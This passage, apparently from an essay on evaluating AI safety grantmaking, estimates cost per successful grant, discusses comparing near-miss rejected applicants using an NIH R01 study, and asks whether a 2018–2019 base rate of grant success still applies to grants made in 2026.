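| Only the six known successes | $178,500 | 6 | $30,000 |
| All 23, missing outcomes counted as failures | $803,650 | 6 | $134,000 |
| All 23, missing outcomes counted as successes | $803,650 | 12 | $67,000 |
| All 28, missing outcomes counted as failures | $998,650 | 6 | $166,000 |
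| All 28, missing outcomes counted as successes | $998,650 | 17 | $59,000 |

Even the most generous assumption gives about twice the cost of the successes alone.

These figures leave out the time people spent choosing grants and applying for them. In the grantmaking.ai round, 581 people or groups applied for a share of $1 million. If each application took eight hours and an hour was worth $50, the applicants' time was worth about $232,000 in total, which would add almost a quarter to the cost of each success.

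A funder can get a low cost per success by choosing easy projects, so a low figure isn't necessarily good value. For a funder that wants hits, the useful figure is total spending divided by the number of hits, though with 23 grants that figure would be extremely uncertain.

### Rejected applicants as a comparison

The effect of a grant is the difference between how often projects succeed with it and how often the same projects would have succeeded without it. A 48% success rate doesn't measure that difference, because some grantees would have found money elsewhere or done the work in their spare time. If a funder backed only people who were certain to succeed anyway, all of its projects would succeed, but its grants would have had no effect.

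Rejected applicants give some idea of what happens without the grant. But comparing all of them with the grantees would be unfair, because a competent funder rejects weaker applications. It is better to compare applicants just above and just below the funding line, since small differences in reviewers' opinions may have decided who got the money.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) used this approach with applications for R01 grants, a major type of research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It covered applications made from 1990 to 2005 by scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. Review scores largely determined who got funding. The 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses around the cut-off had similar publication records, experience and institutions beforehand. The winners' grants averaged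 $1.3 million over five years.

The researchers counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. The near misses also published about as many papers per person, and they kept most of their lead in the five years after that. Someone who looked only at the winners could easily have credited the grants, because the average hit rate for all papers is 5%.

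This comparison included only people who later applied for or received NIH money, so it had its own survivorship problem. In the year after the decision, the share of near misses still active in the NIH system was 11.2 percentage points lower than the share of narrow winners. If the weakest near misses had left, the rest would have looked better even if they had learned nothing from rejection.

Wang and colleagues checked this by removing narrow winners until the same share remained in both groups. To favour the winners, they removed those with the fewest hits and the most papers, which raised the hit rate of the rest. The odds that a paper was a hit were still 17% higher for near misses, down from 25% before the removal. So the departure of weaker scientists may explain part of the difference but apparently not all of it.

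The correction supports the claim that the near misses who stayed did better, but it doesn't show that rejection was good for the group as a whole. Suppose 90% of narrow winners and 79% of near misses stayed active, and that each published the same number of papers. If we count nothing from those who left, the near misses as a group would have produced only about 6% more hits than the winners. The paper's own estimate of hits per person, after the removal, was also higher for the near misses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

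They also compared people by which side of the cut-off they had scored on, whether or not they got the grant, in case officials had made exceptions for promising people who scored slightly too low. Near misses still wrote more highly cited papers, but the p-values for the two main measures were 0.041 and 0.046, which is fairly weak support for such a surprising result. Wang and colleagues said they couldn't tell how far the result applied beyond near misses.

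I doubt that the result carries over to AI safety grants. A biomedical scientist who misses an R01 usually still has a university job, while an independent researcher who misses a six-month stipend may have to leave the field. But the study's design would carry over well, and AI safety funders already have much of what it needs. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, fictionalized to protect the applicants. One reader complained about not knowing which had passed. Because the applicants' identities are hidden, only the fund could find out what happened to them afterward.

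Two practical problems would remain, the first being that rejected applicants often get money anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives quick "speculation grants" before its main rounds, and in past rounds over 95% of the applications it evaluated received one. Many applications to the Long-Term Future Fund went on to Lightcone Commons, a platform that coordinates several funders. A comparison would then show the effect of one funder's refusal, which may be small even if having no funding would be disastrous.

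The other problem is that the samples are small. If all 33 projects that grantmaking.ai funded were among the 91 that reviewers endorsed, a researcher could compare them with the 58 others. With success rates near 50%, the difference between the two groups' rates would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. For the NIH study's two groups of applicants, the same calculation gives about six points. Several AI safety funders would probably have to pool their near misses to learn much from them.

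### Does a rate from 2018 apply to grants made in 2026?

A base rate is useful for a new grant only if the old grants are a suitable reference class. The 2021 review covered grants from November 2018 and April 2019, when the field was much smaller. By its own count, Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, nearly eighty times the total of the 23 reviewed grants.

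This growth could raise or lower the success rate. With more money, funders can support lower-ranked projects that they would have rejected in 2018. But the applicants may also be better, since training programmes have produced many more experienced researchers. Coefficient Giving thinks that more capable AI has made practical safety research easier. A project to write software may succeed more often now, while a project to make advanced AI safe may face a harder problem than it would have in 2018.

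The fund's outgoing lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few other funders were making AI safety grants when the fund began in 2017, but that several now make many. A good project that one funder turns down today can apply to more others. So even if the success rate had stayed at 48%, the share of successes that depended on a particular grant would probably have fallen.

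A researcher also has to decide what makes two sets of grants similar. The Transformative AI Fund is the Long-Term Future Fund's official successor and has much the same scope. But the outgoing lead attributed the old fund's record mostly to the judgement of particular people, and said this was the main reason for not passing on its name. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* takes the same view and declines to apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one. Oliver Habryka, who recommended many of the 2018 and 2019 grants, now runs Lightcone Commons and is one of its evaluators. If judgement matters most, the old success rate may be a better guide to some of that platform's grants than to the new fund's.

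A narrower reference class contains grants more similar to the new one, but fewer of them. Of the 23 reviewed grants, perhaps four or five would resemble a proposal for a six-month interpretability project, too few for a meaningful success rate. Broadening the class adds grants but increases the risk that the important ones are unlike the rest. It makes sense to calculate the rate for a few classes chosen in advance and see whether the decision depends on which one is used.

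Another option is to use the old grants but give them less weight. Suppose that 12 of 20 recent grants succeeded. The recent grants alone give a rate of 60%, and adding the 23 old ones at full weight gives 53%. If each old grant counts for a quarter of a recent one, the rate is

$$\frac{12 + 0.25 \times 11}{20 + 0.25 \times 23} \approx 57\%.$$

The choice of weight hardly matters in this case. But if only two of the 20 recent grants had succeeded, the three methods would give 10%, 30% and 18%, and the researcher should probably stop using the old grants.

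There is no recent base rate of success yet, but it wouldn't be especially hard to get one. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024. Grantees from 2022 have now had about four years to produce results, longer than those in the 2021 review had. A random sample of 50 grants would show roughly whether the success rate had moved far from 48%, but not whether it had moved by five or ten points.
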